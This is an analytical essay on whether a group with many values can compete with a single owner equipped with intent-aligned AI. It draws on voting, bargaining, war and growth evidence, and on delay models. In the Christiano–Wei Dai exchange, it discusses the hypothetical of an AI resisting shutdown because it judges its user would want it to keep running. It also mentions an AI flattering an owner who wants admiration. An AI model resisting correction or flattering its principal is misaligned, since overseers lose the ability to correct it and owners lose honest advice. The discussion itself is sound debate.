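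Dividing the proceeds works badly for anything that loses its value when split. If the alliance's influence consists of military command or the power to make laws, the members need a way to hold it jointly.

### Overruling votes and trusted parties

Christiano also suggests letting a group vote to overrule certain uses of resources, which it can combine with a lottery or a division of the resources. The members might agree, for example, that any five of them can stop a lottery winner from building on the coast. This protects people from the outcomes they fear most, and it requires a collective decision only when someone proposes such a use. It also moves most of the voting to after the race, when delay does less harm.

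If blocking a project takes five votes, the three members who want the coast left alone can't protect it without help. But if one vote is enough, any member can hold up any project and demand payment to let it go ahead.

The group can also delegate authority, either to several bodies with different tasks or to a party that all the members trust. A standing mandate, granted in advance, is one form of delegation. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* gives a reason why members might choose to delegate. In its model, a group makes offers to an outside party without knowing how firm that party is. Every member favours tougher offers than she would make alone, because a tough offer reveals how firm the other side is, which reduces disagreement within the group. But tough offers may also make the talks fail. To limit that risk, the members whose votes are decisive give up their influence over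 the offers one after another.

This result is theoretical and doesn't address what the trusted party will do with its position. A treasurer who holds all the alliance's resources may become hard to remove. An intent-aligned AI has no ambition of its own to keep the position, which makes it an attractive treasurer, but it needs a way to determine whose instructions to follow if the members disagree.

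Christiano thought these devices together made the coordination problem fairly minor. He added that many of them work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust each other to use a win decently. The devices are least reliable in groups with the deepest disagreements, which are also the groups that need them most. Wei Dai replied that coordination could be hard even in the long run, and cited Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Dai was unsure which side was right.

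### Members who care what others do

A member may be content with her own one-seventh share and still object to what the others do with theirs. Christiano calls such wishes "meddling preferences". In the alliance, the three who want an untouched coast will not accept a division that lets the other four build the port with their own money. The more a member cares about how the others spend their shares, the less an independent share is worth to her.

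Threats are another problem for Taylor's argument. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents share one set of values and 1% share another. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy this strategy because it doesn't want the world destroyed. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, noted that Taylor's argument leaves this case out. Her players always divide the same total, so none can threaten to shrink it.

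Forethought gives a smaller example in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. A member of the alliance could threaten the coast in the same way. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, so the members could promise in advance not to make threats. But it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would last. The owner doesn't have this problem inside his own organisation, because nobody else there controls resources independently of him.

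### Disputed ways of gaining power

The agreement to gather influence first also assumes that the members accept the same ways of gathering it. One may refuse to deceive customers, another to sell weapons, and a third to work with a dictator. Christiano admitted that an actor without such scruples could pull ahead. He thought strategy-stealing probably fails if the scruples are strong, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He didn't expect this to matter much in practice, but he wasn't confident.

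Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, takes the danger more seriously and thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and people who object to these can't adopt it without losing part of what they wanted to protect.

Scruples can slow the owner down too, so they put the alliance at a special disadvantage only if seven people's scruples rule out more methods than one person's, which depends on how the members decide. Suppose each person independently objects to one method in ten. The owner can then use 90% of the available methods. If each of the alliance's seven members has a veto, the alliance can use 0.9^7 of them, or about 48%. If four votes are needed to forbid a method, it can use more than 99%. Majority rule would therefore make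 the alliance less scrupulous than the owner, but only because it often overrides members who think a method is wrong, and those members may prefer to leave.

### An AI that respects its users' mistakes

Even if all seven agree on the goal and the methods, they may misjudge which resources to gather. They are then open to Wei Dai's objection that an AI which respects its users' mistakes will lose ground. Users may, for example, fail to adopt a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough.

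Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than narrow orders such as "Start a car company". An AI given the broader instruction can choose the business itself, so its users' poor judgement about cars does no harm.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that such an AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano explained that the narrow designs were steps in training, and that the finished AI would be more capable. By short-term preferences he meant what users would want on reflection about matters such as resources and control. Wei Dai then asked whether such an AI might resist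 being shut down if it judged that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that they couldn't correct, but he thought it might be wise to insist on correctability anyway, as a safeguard.

They also disagreed about what happens when users fail to see the value of a resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes many years to develop. Christiano said that if the users expect their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, the AI will serve them better by doing what the rivals do. Wei Dai compared the users' situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting the better positions, but the only thing he could do about it was hand every move over to an AI of his own. Christiano had already said he wouldn't have time to continue,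 and the exchange ended without agreement.

Christiano's reply works for the alliance as long as all seven members would, on reflection, want more influence, which seems likely. It helps less with the other half of his instruction, that the users should stay in control. For the owner, this means he can still give orders, but for the alliance it could mean that any four members can give orders or that all seven must consent, and the AI has to know which before it can protect their control. If the members decide to hand over every move, as Wei Dai's chess player must, they have to agree on that too.

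### Stopping a rival

A large group can sometimes block its rival instead of matching the rival's strategy. Christiano concludes that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", for example by banning dangerous weapons instead of building more of them. This requires less agreement among the members than a shared plan for the future. People who disagree about nearly everything may still agree that one company should not control the world's armed forces.

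The alliance can't use this remedy alone, because it has only half the resources. It would need outside allies and would have to coordinate with them too. The remedy fits a whole society facing one ambitious firm much better than it fits a contest between equals. The society also has to act while it is still the stronger side, so it can't leave every decision until later.

Carlsmith expects that the best futures would need some limits on such competition, but he finds the prospect frightening. A power strong enough to hold back every dangerous competitor could also suppress harmless ones, and it could bring stagnation or totalitarian rule. The people who set it up might not get the version they hoped for. A group with many values has a particular reason for caution, because a faction that captured such a power could use it against the other members.

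## The case that groups compete better, and the record of states and firms

In both views above, deciding together is a burden that a group has to reduce or postpone. People who hold the third view think shared control also makes a group stronger, and they can cite a long record. Democracies have won most of their wars since 1815, most rich countries are democracies, and many of the largest firms have thousands of owners. But all this happened while rulers and employers needed large numbers of people to work, fight and pass on what they knew, and AI could change that.

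### Information and mistakes

A group may make fewer mistakes because its members know different things. Suppose the alliance has to judge whether a project will be profitable, and each of the seven members has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for the owner judging alone with the same ability. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

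He could get the same benefit by asking seven advisers and doing what most of them recommend, if they advised him honestly. But their jobs depend on him, and an adviser who expects to suffer for bringing bad news has a reason to agree with him. If all seven guess at his opinion, they will only repeat it back to him. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, says dictators work in an "information-poor environment". A dictator can't tell whether his supporters are sincere or will desert him as soon as they think they can remove him. The alliance's members have less reason to flatter whoever proposed the project, because she can't dismiss them.

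Four of the alliance's seven members can also vote down a bad project, whereas an owner may ignore excellent advice. Voting only helps if the members judge better than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Members who all rely on the same source will also make the same mistakes, so the alliance loses most of this advantage if all seven ask their AI what to think.

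### Promises to lenders

A ruler who can cancel his debts at will has to pay more to borrow. Suppose lenders want an expected return of 5%. They will charge about 6% interest if they see a 1% chance of losing everything, and about 17% if they see a 10% chance. Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, argue that this helps liberal states in long international contests. Their institutions let holders of government debt punish leaders who default, so these states can borrow more, and at lower rates, than states whose rulers can default freely. Nikhil Kalyanpur, in his blog The Price of Power, explains the link to military strength. A government with good credit can borrow in a crisis and avoid sudden taxes that might provoke unrest, and this advantage adds up over decades.

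Kalyanpur also describes a challenge to the argument. Sebastian Saiegh found that, in the developing world, democracies reschedule their debts more often than dictatorships and do not pay systematically different interest rates once lenders have allowed for risk. The original argument assumes that creditors take part in the borrower's politics, but foreign banks cannot vote there.

The alliance therefore becomes a safer borrower if someone who would lose from a default can block it, such as a member who has lent the alliance money. Having seven members isn't enough by itself. The owner has no such person in his organisation, and his AI follows his latest order, so it will help him break a promise it helped him make.

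### A stronger bargaining hand

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being less free to make concessions. If the other side knows that he can't offer more, it has to accept his terms or go without a deal. Robert Putnam applied the idea to diplomacy in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In Putnam's account, a national leader negotiates with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home who have to approve the result. The "win-set" is his term for the range of deals that those people would approve, and a small win-set can bring the leader better terms.

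Suppose the alliance and the owner are dividing 100 tonnes of fish. The owner and the alliance's negotiator would each accept as little as 30 rather than have no deal. The alliance's share can then be anywhere from 30 to 70, and it gets 50 if they settle in the middle. If the alliance's members will approve only a deal that gives them at least 50, the range narrows to 50 to 70 and the middle rises to 60. The owner could claim that he too needs 50, but everyone knows he can change his mind.

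The tactic can easily go wrong. If the members insist on 75, no deal is possible and both sides get nothing. The members' differences also matter more than their number. Seven people who would all approve any deal above 30 give their negotiator no extra bargaining power, but if their demands conflict, there may be no deal they would approve.

### One person to persuade, threaten or replace

A unitary actor is also vulnerable because so much depends on one person. When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC without an adult heir, his generals fought over his empire for decades and broke it up. A business owner who dies without a clear will can leave a similar dispute. The alliance can lose a member and carry on under the same rules if it has a rule for replacing her.

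A rival who wants to misuse the owner's resources has to deceive or coerce only the owner. If a trick has a 20% chance of fooling any one person, it has only about a 3% chance of fooling a majority of the alliance's seven members, assuming they don't influence each other. This protection depends on the voting rule. Requiring all seven votes for every decision makes the alliance hard to capture, but a rival who merely wants to obstruct it then has to fool only one member, and the chance of fooling at least one is 79%.

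### Democracies at war

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies, where control is shared, have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They give two reasons, both based on popular consent. Elected leaders expect to lose office if they lose a war, so they mostly start wars that they can win. And societies that value the individual produce soldiers who take more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam tested and rejected other explanations, including that democracies win because they are richer or because other democracies come to their aid. They also argue that democratic leaders who act in secret, and so without consent, begin to behave like undemocratic ones and get into hopeless ventures.

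Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, disputes nearly all of this. He first counted the wars again with newer data, using two methods. The political scientist David Lake's method includes only wars that involve a clearly democratic state, meaning one that scores at least 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. Desch found 31 of these and set aside three draws. Democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82%. Reiter and Stam's method compares the two sides in each war, whatever their scores. The more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71%.

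Desch thinks most of these wars are unfair tests. In the data, the Second World War is a single democratic victory, but he divides it into three wars. In 1940, Germany defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although the two sides were roughly equal in strength. In the later European war, the Soviet Union did most of the fighting, and about 85% of the German army was on the eastern front for most of that time. In the Pacific, Japan faced opponents who made 13 times as much iron and steel. Desch excludes wars that one side could hardly lose, wars that democracies won mainly through a non-democratic ally, and wars that mattered far more to one side than to the other. After these and similar exclusions, the more democratic side won 12 of 21 wars, and clearly democratic states won 6 of 9.

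These samples are too small to settle much. A fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 21 throws about a third of the time, and at least 6 times in 9 about a quarter of the time. Desch also ran a simple statistical model on all 197 of Reiter and Stam's cases and found that democracy made victory significantly more likely. When he kept only 34 fair cases and corrected some errors, the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.0359 to 0.0364, but its margin of error more than doubled, so the effect was no longer significant. Desch's fair cases don't confirm that democracy helps, but they give little reason to think it has no effect.

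His alternative explanations are harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States account for 75% of the victories by the most democratic states in the data, so anything else those three countries share could explain the pattern. Wealth, education, strong allies and a protective sea may make a country more likely both to become democratic and to win wars. Britain has won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648 and France 18 of 31, and both figures include long periods before either country was a democracy.

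Desch adds that very autocratic states also win often, and that states in the middle of the scale do worst. He suggests that victory may depend on whether a regime is settled, because the states in the middle are often in transition. If he is right, a group suffers in war when its members are still fighting over who gets to decide, not because many people share in its decisions.

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that democracies' statistical advantage depends on leaving out wars that ended in a draw. Once he included them, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether or not they had started the war. He also studied Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam. Top officials knew that escalation was likely to lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson went ahead partly because he thought that withdrawal would cause a backlash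 and destroy his social programme. His dependence on public support therefore helped push him into a bad war, whereas under Reiter and Stam's theory it should have kept him out. Reiter, Stam and Downes (2009) continued the dispute later that year in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*.

Allies may explain more of democracies' success in war than Reiter and Stam allowed. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies win because they fight in larger and stronger coalitions. They may give up less by joining one, since the gains they fight for are easier to share without reducing what each winner gets. For instance, a coalition that fights to keep a sea route open can give every member full use of it, but one that fights for a gold mine has to divide the gold. According to *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025), though, a democracy's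 chance of winning appears to fall as a war goes on, which fits poorly with the idea that good credit lets democracies outlast their enemies.

### Democracy and growth

The evidence on growth is stronger. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. Countries often become democratic after an economic crisis, so some of their later growth may be recovery. The economists allowed for this by comparing countries with similar recent growth, and they also controlled for lasting differences between countries. They got similar results when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would become democratic.

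A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year. It could matter a good deal in a contest between equals but would not decide one. If two countries start with the same output and only one becomes 20% richer, its share of their combined output rises from 50% to about 55%.

Other research is less clear about where the gain comes from. The evidence is mixed for the popular theory that democracies are more inventive. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, cites one study of 132 countries that found autocracies less innovative and two others that found no link. Acemoglu and his co-authors point to investment, schooling, economic reforms, better public services and less unrest. A ruler could in principle provide most of these without sharing power, but he may have less reason to.

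### Who owns firms

The record of firms gives less support to shared control. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asks why investors own most large companies when workers, suppliers or customers could. He argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group can hold it at the lowest total cost. That total includes the costs to people who deal with the firm without owning it, since the firm may exploit them, and the costs to the owners of supervising managers, bearing risk and making decisions together.

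Hansmann thinks the difficulty of deciding together explains a great deal. A listed company may have a million shareholders, but nearly all of them want a high return. Workers at a car company want different things. Older workers may care about pensions and younger ones about training, and if the company has to close one of two plants, each plant's workers will want to close the other. If the workers own the company, they may spend a lot of time on these quarrels and then make poor decisions because the larger faction wins at everyone else's expense.

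The successful cooperatives fit this account fairly well. Partners in law and accounting firms do similar work. The worker-owned plywood companies of the American Pacific Northwest usually paid all their members alike. Farmers' marketing cooperatives tend to handle a single crop, so every member gains from a higher price. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country fit less easily, because their workers do many different jobs. Hansmann points to rules there that limit the workers' direct control over managers.

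By Hansmann's argument, a group with differing interests can still do well to own a firm together if the alternative is to depend on a firm that has power over them and would cost them more. For example, dairy farmers might have only one buyer, a private creamery that pays them 10% less than their milk is worth. If running their own creamery would cost them 4% in meetings and bad compromises, they should own it. If letting wheat growers join would raise that cost to 12%, they would do better to sell to the private creamery.

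Workers may also lack the money to buy a factory, or may not want their savings and their wages to depend on the same firm. Either obstacle would make worker-owned firms rarer even if workers agreed about everything, so Hansmann's evidence can't show exactly how much disagreement holds these firms back.

### What the record compares

Neither the wars nor the firms provide a direct comparison between seven people and one. A dictator usually depends on generals, party officials or relatives who want different things, so an autocracy may have many values too. A democracy at war normally puts one elected leader or a small cabinet in charge of the fighting. The million shareholders of a listed company are close to a single actor.

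Democracies also differ from dictatorships in their courts, newspapers, schools and property laws. Any of these could help a country to grow or to win wars, and a group can share control without having them. Taking votes does not give the alliance a free press, for example. A better test would compare groups that differed only in how many people had a say and how far they disagreed. Hansmann's evidence on cooperatives comes closest to this, and it suggests that disagreement raises their costs.

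### What AI could replace

Some advantages of shared control exist because a society needs people's labour, others because it needs their knowledge, and others because people can refuse their consent.

| Advantage | What it has depended on | What an intent-aligned AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who take the initiative | Human labour | Autonomous weapons could do much of the fighting |
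| Growth through better schooling | Human labour | Machines could do most of the work that people trained for |
| Information from many sources | Human knowledge | One AI could gather and analyse it for a central ruler |
| Leaders who avoid reckless projects | Consent | AI can warn a ruler, but it leaves the decision to him |
| Cheaper credit | Consent | A unitary actor could catch up if AI let him make unbreakable promises |
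| A stronger bargaining hand | Consent | The same kind of promise would let him tie his own hands |

The advantages that depend on people's labour look the least secure. If machines fight wars, the initiative of free citizens no longer helps win battles, and a state with a small, obedient population could field as strong an army as a state with a large, loyal one.

The arguments about knowledge are more evenly balanced. Von Knebel thinks better decision-making is the democratic strength that automation is most likely to remove. His reason is similar to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's answer to Hayek, that AI can handle information that once overwhelmed central planners. He adds that a government that ignores privacy can put all its data in one place. (Wei Dai's prediction about nationalised economies assumes something similar.) Boix says rulers can already learn a good deal about their citizens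 without free elections. The Chinese state, for example, monitors social media to find out what people are unhappy about and adjusts its policies accordingly.

AI could also reduce the problem of flattering advisers. It has no job to lose, so it can tell the owner that his plan is bad. It will probably do so if he wants the truth, but it may flatter him if he wants admiration. His AI can make him better informed than any earlier ruler, but he can still ignore what it tells him.

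The advantages that rest on consent are the most durable, because a unitary actor can't copy them without giving up some control. But a leader needs other people's consent only while they can withhold something that matters to him. Each member of the alliance owns a seventh of its resources, so the others have to take her seriously even if nobody needs her labour. Most citizens have no comparable asset, and their power over their rulers comes largely from their work, taxes and military service.

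### Automation and the survival of democracy

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argues that automation may remove the conditions that made democracy viable. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and almost all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Other trends that lasted about as long as the recent spread of democracy have reversed, including its earlier spread in ancient Greece.

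His economic argument builds on the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from the policies voters want, or more to fear from a revolt. Industrialisation had both effects. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can easily divide an estate among the people who farm it. A car factory is harder to divide without damage, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools, since they needed educated workers. Crowds in the new cities could threaten the government, and conscripts could demand the vote in return for fighting.

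Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting. Automated police could put down protests without relying on officers who might sympathise with the crowd. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class of people living on welfare payments might vote to take much of the elites' wealth. Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialisation and automation that happens to favour democracy. He estimated that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies.

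Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He separates the forces that led elites to share power from the strengths that helped democracies outperform their rivals, and he thinks automation would weaken both. He sees little reason for democracies to keep an edge in research once AI does most of it, and he expects autocracies to deploy controversial weapons with less hesitation. He describes two likely routes to decline. In one, rising inequality makes democracy more costly to the rich, who block redistribution and so make inequality worse. In the other, rulers no longer depend on citizens because their armies are automated.

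*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests asking how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force. Historically, a ruler who wanted to watch or suppress a population needed many informants, police officers and soldiers, and any of them could refuse. AI could reduce the number needed even if every court, party and newspaper stayed in place.

### Replies to the automation argument

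One reader of Garfinkel's essay thought his figure was too confident, because some trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last much longer, and nobody had counted how many such trends reversed. Garfinkel agreed that a database of these trends would be useful. He had also warned that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and that his own leaves out culture.

In a more substantial reply, Boix expects elections to limit the damage, because politicians who want to stay in office have to respond when a new technology harms many voters. They can pay for retraining, redistribute income or slow the technology down. He also notes that democracy broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007, but never in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. Wealth seems to make the rich more tolerant of taxes, and AI should make advanced countries wealthier.

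Boix is optimistic only if the shock is not too sudden and politicians answer to voters more than to donors. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. The historical record may also be a poor guide, because the rich democracies of the twentieth century depended on their workers. His optimism is limited to countries where democracy is already strong. He expects AI to make dictatorships more secure and to weaken democracy in many poorer countries.

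Boix and von Knebel differ on whether AI wealth will be easy to move. If owners can take their assets abroad, governments can't tax them heavily, so the owners have less to fear from voters. Boix expects digital know-how to be mobile. Von Knebel worries that data and computing power may be more like oil, which stays in one place and has often helped dictators stay in power. Trained models are much easier to move abroad than data centres and their power stations, so the answer may depend on which is scarcer.

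Autonomous weapons could also spread. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that they will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers might then have reason to fear their citizens again, but citizens would also have reason to fear one another.

Garfinkel's argument also addresses a different question from this report's. He asks whether elites within a state will keep sharing power with people they no longer need. A democracy could be perfectly competitive with other states and still have a coup take power from its voters. The alliance is safer on this point, because its members began with equal resources and none can disenfranchise the others without a fight. Von Knebel's argument about lost strengths applies to the alliance more directly. But losing an advantage only brings a group level with its rival, and the group falls behind if the drawbacks of deciding together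 remain after the benefits have gone.

Boix suggests a policy that would make citizens' position more like that of the alliance's members. If AI creates a permanently unemployed class, the state could give everyone some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on anyone's need for their labour. This would give them bargaining power only if the government couldn't take the capital back.

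## What slow collective decisions cost in a fast contest

Some of a group's delay is the time its members need to read documents, meet and vote. A more harmful kind can arise even when all members agree that the group must act, because each may hope that someone else will bear the burden. This kind of delay can last for years, and economists have studied it in governments that put off raising taxes.

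### Waiting for someone else to pay

Governments sometimes borrow and print money long after everyone can see that taxes will have to rise, even though waiting makes the problem worse. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) explains this delay as a war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize. Fighting hurts both of them, and the one that holds out longer wins.

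The alliance could get into a similar fight. Suppose it needs a sea wall that costs 100, and its two factions disagree about how to split the bill. The faction that gives in first will pay 70 and the other will pay 30, so a faction saves 40 if the other side gives in first. If a faction loses 2 each week without a wall, it should hold out as long as the other side has more than a 5% chance (2/40) of giving in during the next week. That chance may be high at first, because the other faction might be suffering badly. Each week the other faction holds out makes it less likely that it is suffering badly, so the chance falls. Once it reaches 5%, the first faction should give in.

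In Alesina and Drazen's model, the group that concedes pays a fraction α of the new taxes, where α is more than one half. Until then, the government covers part of its deficit with inflation or other damaging taxes, which hurt both groups. Each group knows how much it suffers but can only guess about the other. It concedes when

h(2α − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − α).

h is the rate at which the other group is likely to concede, r is the interest rate, γ is the fraction of the deficit that the damaging taxes cover, and θ is the group's extra loss from each unit of those taxes. The left side is the expected gain from waiting another moment, and the right side is the cost. Suppose r is 5%, γ is one half and θ is 1. If the conceding group pays 55% of the new taxes, waiting is worthwhile only if the other group's rate of conceding is above about 24% a year. If the conceding group pays 75%, a rate of about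 4% a year is enough.

The model predicts no delay if the two groups split the burden equally, because neither gains by waiting. A single decision-maker also acts at once, since he knows he will have to bear the burden eventually. Even groups that differ act at once if everyone knows which one suffers most from waiting, because that group can't hope to outlast the others. So the delay depends on both an uneven burden and doubt about who will give in first. An alliance of seven that shared every burden equally would have no such reason to delay.

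Alesina and Drazen point to several historical cases that fit. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French currency in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had proposed in 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 contained many measures the government had previously rejected. In both countries, people eventually accepted terms they could have had earlier. But Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate their model and did not test it on a full sample. They also say that no single model can explain every delay.

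Competition from the owner could make the alliance's factions settle sooner, because they would lose more by waiting. If a faction lost 4 for each week without the wall, it would give in once the chance of the other side conceding fell to 10%. But the contest might also raise the price of the wall. If the bill doubled as well, a faction would save 80 by outlasting the other, and the threshold would return to 5%, so the greater urgency wouldn't lead to quicker agreement.

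### Majority bargaining

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a group that can agree immediately on how to divide a fixed sum. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others vote on it straight away. If a majority rejects it, the group draws another proposer, and the sum falls to a fraction δ of its previous value.

Suppose the seven members of the alliance bargain in this way. A member who turns down an offer would get a seventh of the sum on average in the next round, which is worth δ/7 to her now. The proposer therefore offers δ/7 to three of the others, gives the remaining three nothing and keeps the rest. If δ is 0.9, three members get about 13% each and the proposer keeps 61%. The proposal passes in the first round by four votes to three.

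Baron and Ferejohn assume that a majority can bind everyone, that the proposer can choose the shares, and that members know what the others would accept. Alesina and Drazen instead assume that any group can delay a settlement, that the shares are fixed in advance, and that no group knows how long the others can hold out.

Agreement also takes longer if members can amend a proposal before the final vote. Suppose the proposer offers something to only three of the other six members. A second member, chosen at random from those six, may then call the vote or propose a change. There is a one in two chance that this member was offered nothing, in which case she will propose a change. The first proposer can avoid this by offering something to all six, but then she keeps less.

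Quick agreement under majority rule can therefore produce a very unequal split, and urgency makes the split more unequal. If delay halves the value of the sum, the proposer needs to offer only about 7% to each of her three supporters and keeps 79%. The three members who get nothing might then leave, and the alliance would have decided quickly but lost some of the advantages of size.

### A cost that compounds

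The amount of work a group loses to a slow decision depends on how much has to stop while the members decide. In an invented example, an alliance makes six joint decisions a year, and each holds up half of its work for 14 days. It loses 6 × 14 × ½ = 42 days of work, or 11.5% of the year. With eighteen such decisions, it loses 126 days, or 34.5%.

Suppose each side doubles in size every year when it isn't delayed, and the owner is never delayed. If the alliance loses a fraction d of its working time to delays, its size relative to the owner's after t years is 2^(−dt). The table compares this with a single six-month delay at the start, after which the alliance grows as fast as the owner.

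| Years | Six decisions a year | Eighteen decisions a year | One six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

After one year, the single delay has done the most harm of the three, but its effect stays the same while the effects of the other two keep growing. Six decisions a year do more harm than the single delay after a little over four years, and eighteen a year do more after about a year and a half.

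In the long run, then, the lasting difference in growth matters more, as in Wei Dai's prediction about countries. For example, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of around 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

The single delay leaves the alliance behind by a constant factor only if the growth rate is constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider growth that keeps accelerating. In their example, one economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and a second economy follows the same path one unit of time ahead. The second economy is about 20 times as large as the first at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. If AI made growth accelerate like this, even one long quarrel at the start could put the alliance far behind.

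The table also leaves out the owner's own delays. If he takes four days over each decision and the same half of his work has to wait, the alliance's disadvantage with six decisions a year falls from 42 days to 30. The alliance may also use the extra time well, such as by noticing a mistake that the owner misses. Even if the owner had no delays, the alliance could make up for six slow decisions a year by producing about 13% more growth per day than he does, or for eighteen by producing about 53% more. Better judgement could plausibly produce the extra 13%, but 53% would be much harder.

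### When being slower matters less

If growth levels off, a slower side can catch up. Suppose each side can double seven times before it runs out of land and energy. The owner reaches that limit in 7 years, and the alliance with eighteen decisions a year reaches it in 10.7. They end up the same size, as long as the owner hasn't taken the alliance's land by then. If they share the same stock of land, the side that grows faster will claim more of it before it runs out.

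Easy defence also helps. An alliance with a tenth of the owner's resources may still keep its coast if the owner would lose more by attacking than it would gain by taking the coast. The alliance would have less influence over everything else, but its members could go on living as they chose.

Easy defence helps the alliance less when there is unclaimed territory. It would protect what the alliance already has, but also whatever the owner claimed while the alliance was still deciding. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, and infer that the first to settle one might keep it indefinitely. The same would be true of a mineral deposit or a good site for power stations on Earth.

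### Decisions at the pace of AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They don't expect institutions to speed up as much. People would still need time to understand a problem, and many official bodies follow fixed timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American regulators held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced. One possible reason is that they must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

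If events moved ten times as fast, the alliance might face sixty decisions a year where it used to face six. At 14 days each, taken one after another, they would require 840 days of discussion a year. The members would have to discuss several at once, spend less time on each or leave some of them undecided. (AI-assisted deliberation might shorten the 14 days.)

Deciding faster has its own risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide. The owner would face the same risk, because he also needs time to think.

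In 2026, developers used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. A rival doing a similar job could finish while the alliance was still discussing one of its 14-day decisions. But porting suits AI unusually well because the existing program shows what the new version has to do. Fourteen days of discussion would matter less for a harbour, which takes longer to build.

### NATO's targets in Kosovo

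When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, its governing council could act only if all 19 members agreed. Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001) gives the dates of the main decisions. On 30 January, the council authorised the secretary general to begin the first phase of bombing once diplomacy had failed. The bombing began on 24 March. The council approved a second phase on 27 March and on 30 March in effect allowed a third, which it never formally approved.

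The full council could decide within days, but approving individual targets was much slower. Planners in several countries assembled a file on each target, lawyers checked it, and it went up through the chain of command. The United States, Britain and France could each review any target that was politically important or close to civilians. The pilots needed three nights to get through the 51 targets that NATO had approved at the start, and after a week General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, had only 100 targets. Officials reported that NATO had called off up to half of the proposed strikes that week. Bad weather was one reason, but in many cases an ally had refused to approve the target.

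Clark then asked the council to let him attack broad classes of military targets, such as air defences and supply sources, at his own discretion, and it agreed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*, NATO flew about 92 strike sorties a day in the first month and more than 300 a day in the next two weeks. Faster approval can't explain the whole increase, because NATO also sent more aircraft to the region as the war went on.

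Many of the delays had causes other than the number of allies. NATO had expected the bombing to last only a few days, so it did not have a smooth process for choosing targets until late April. The American commanders also disagreed about targets. Clark wanted to attack Serbian troops in Kosovo, whereas General Michael Short, who ran the air operation, wanted to hit power stations and government ministries in Belgrade. Lambeth contrasts this with the 1991 Gulf War, when another coalition worked together relatively smoothly and the overall commander accepted his air commander's plan.

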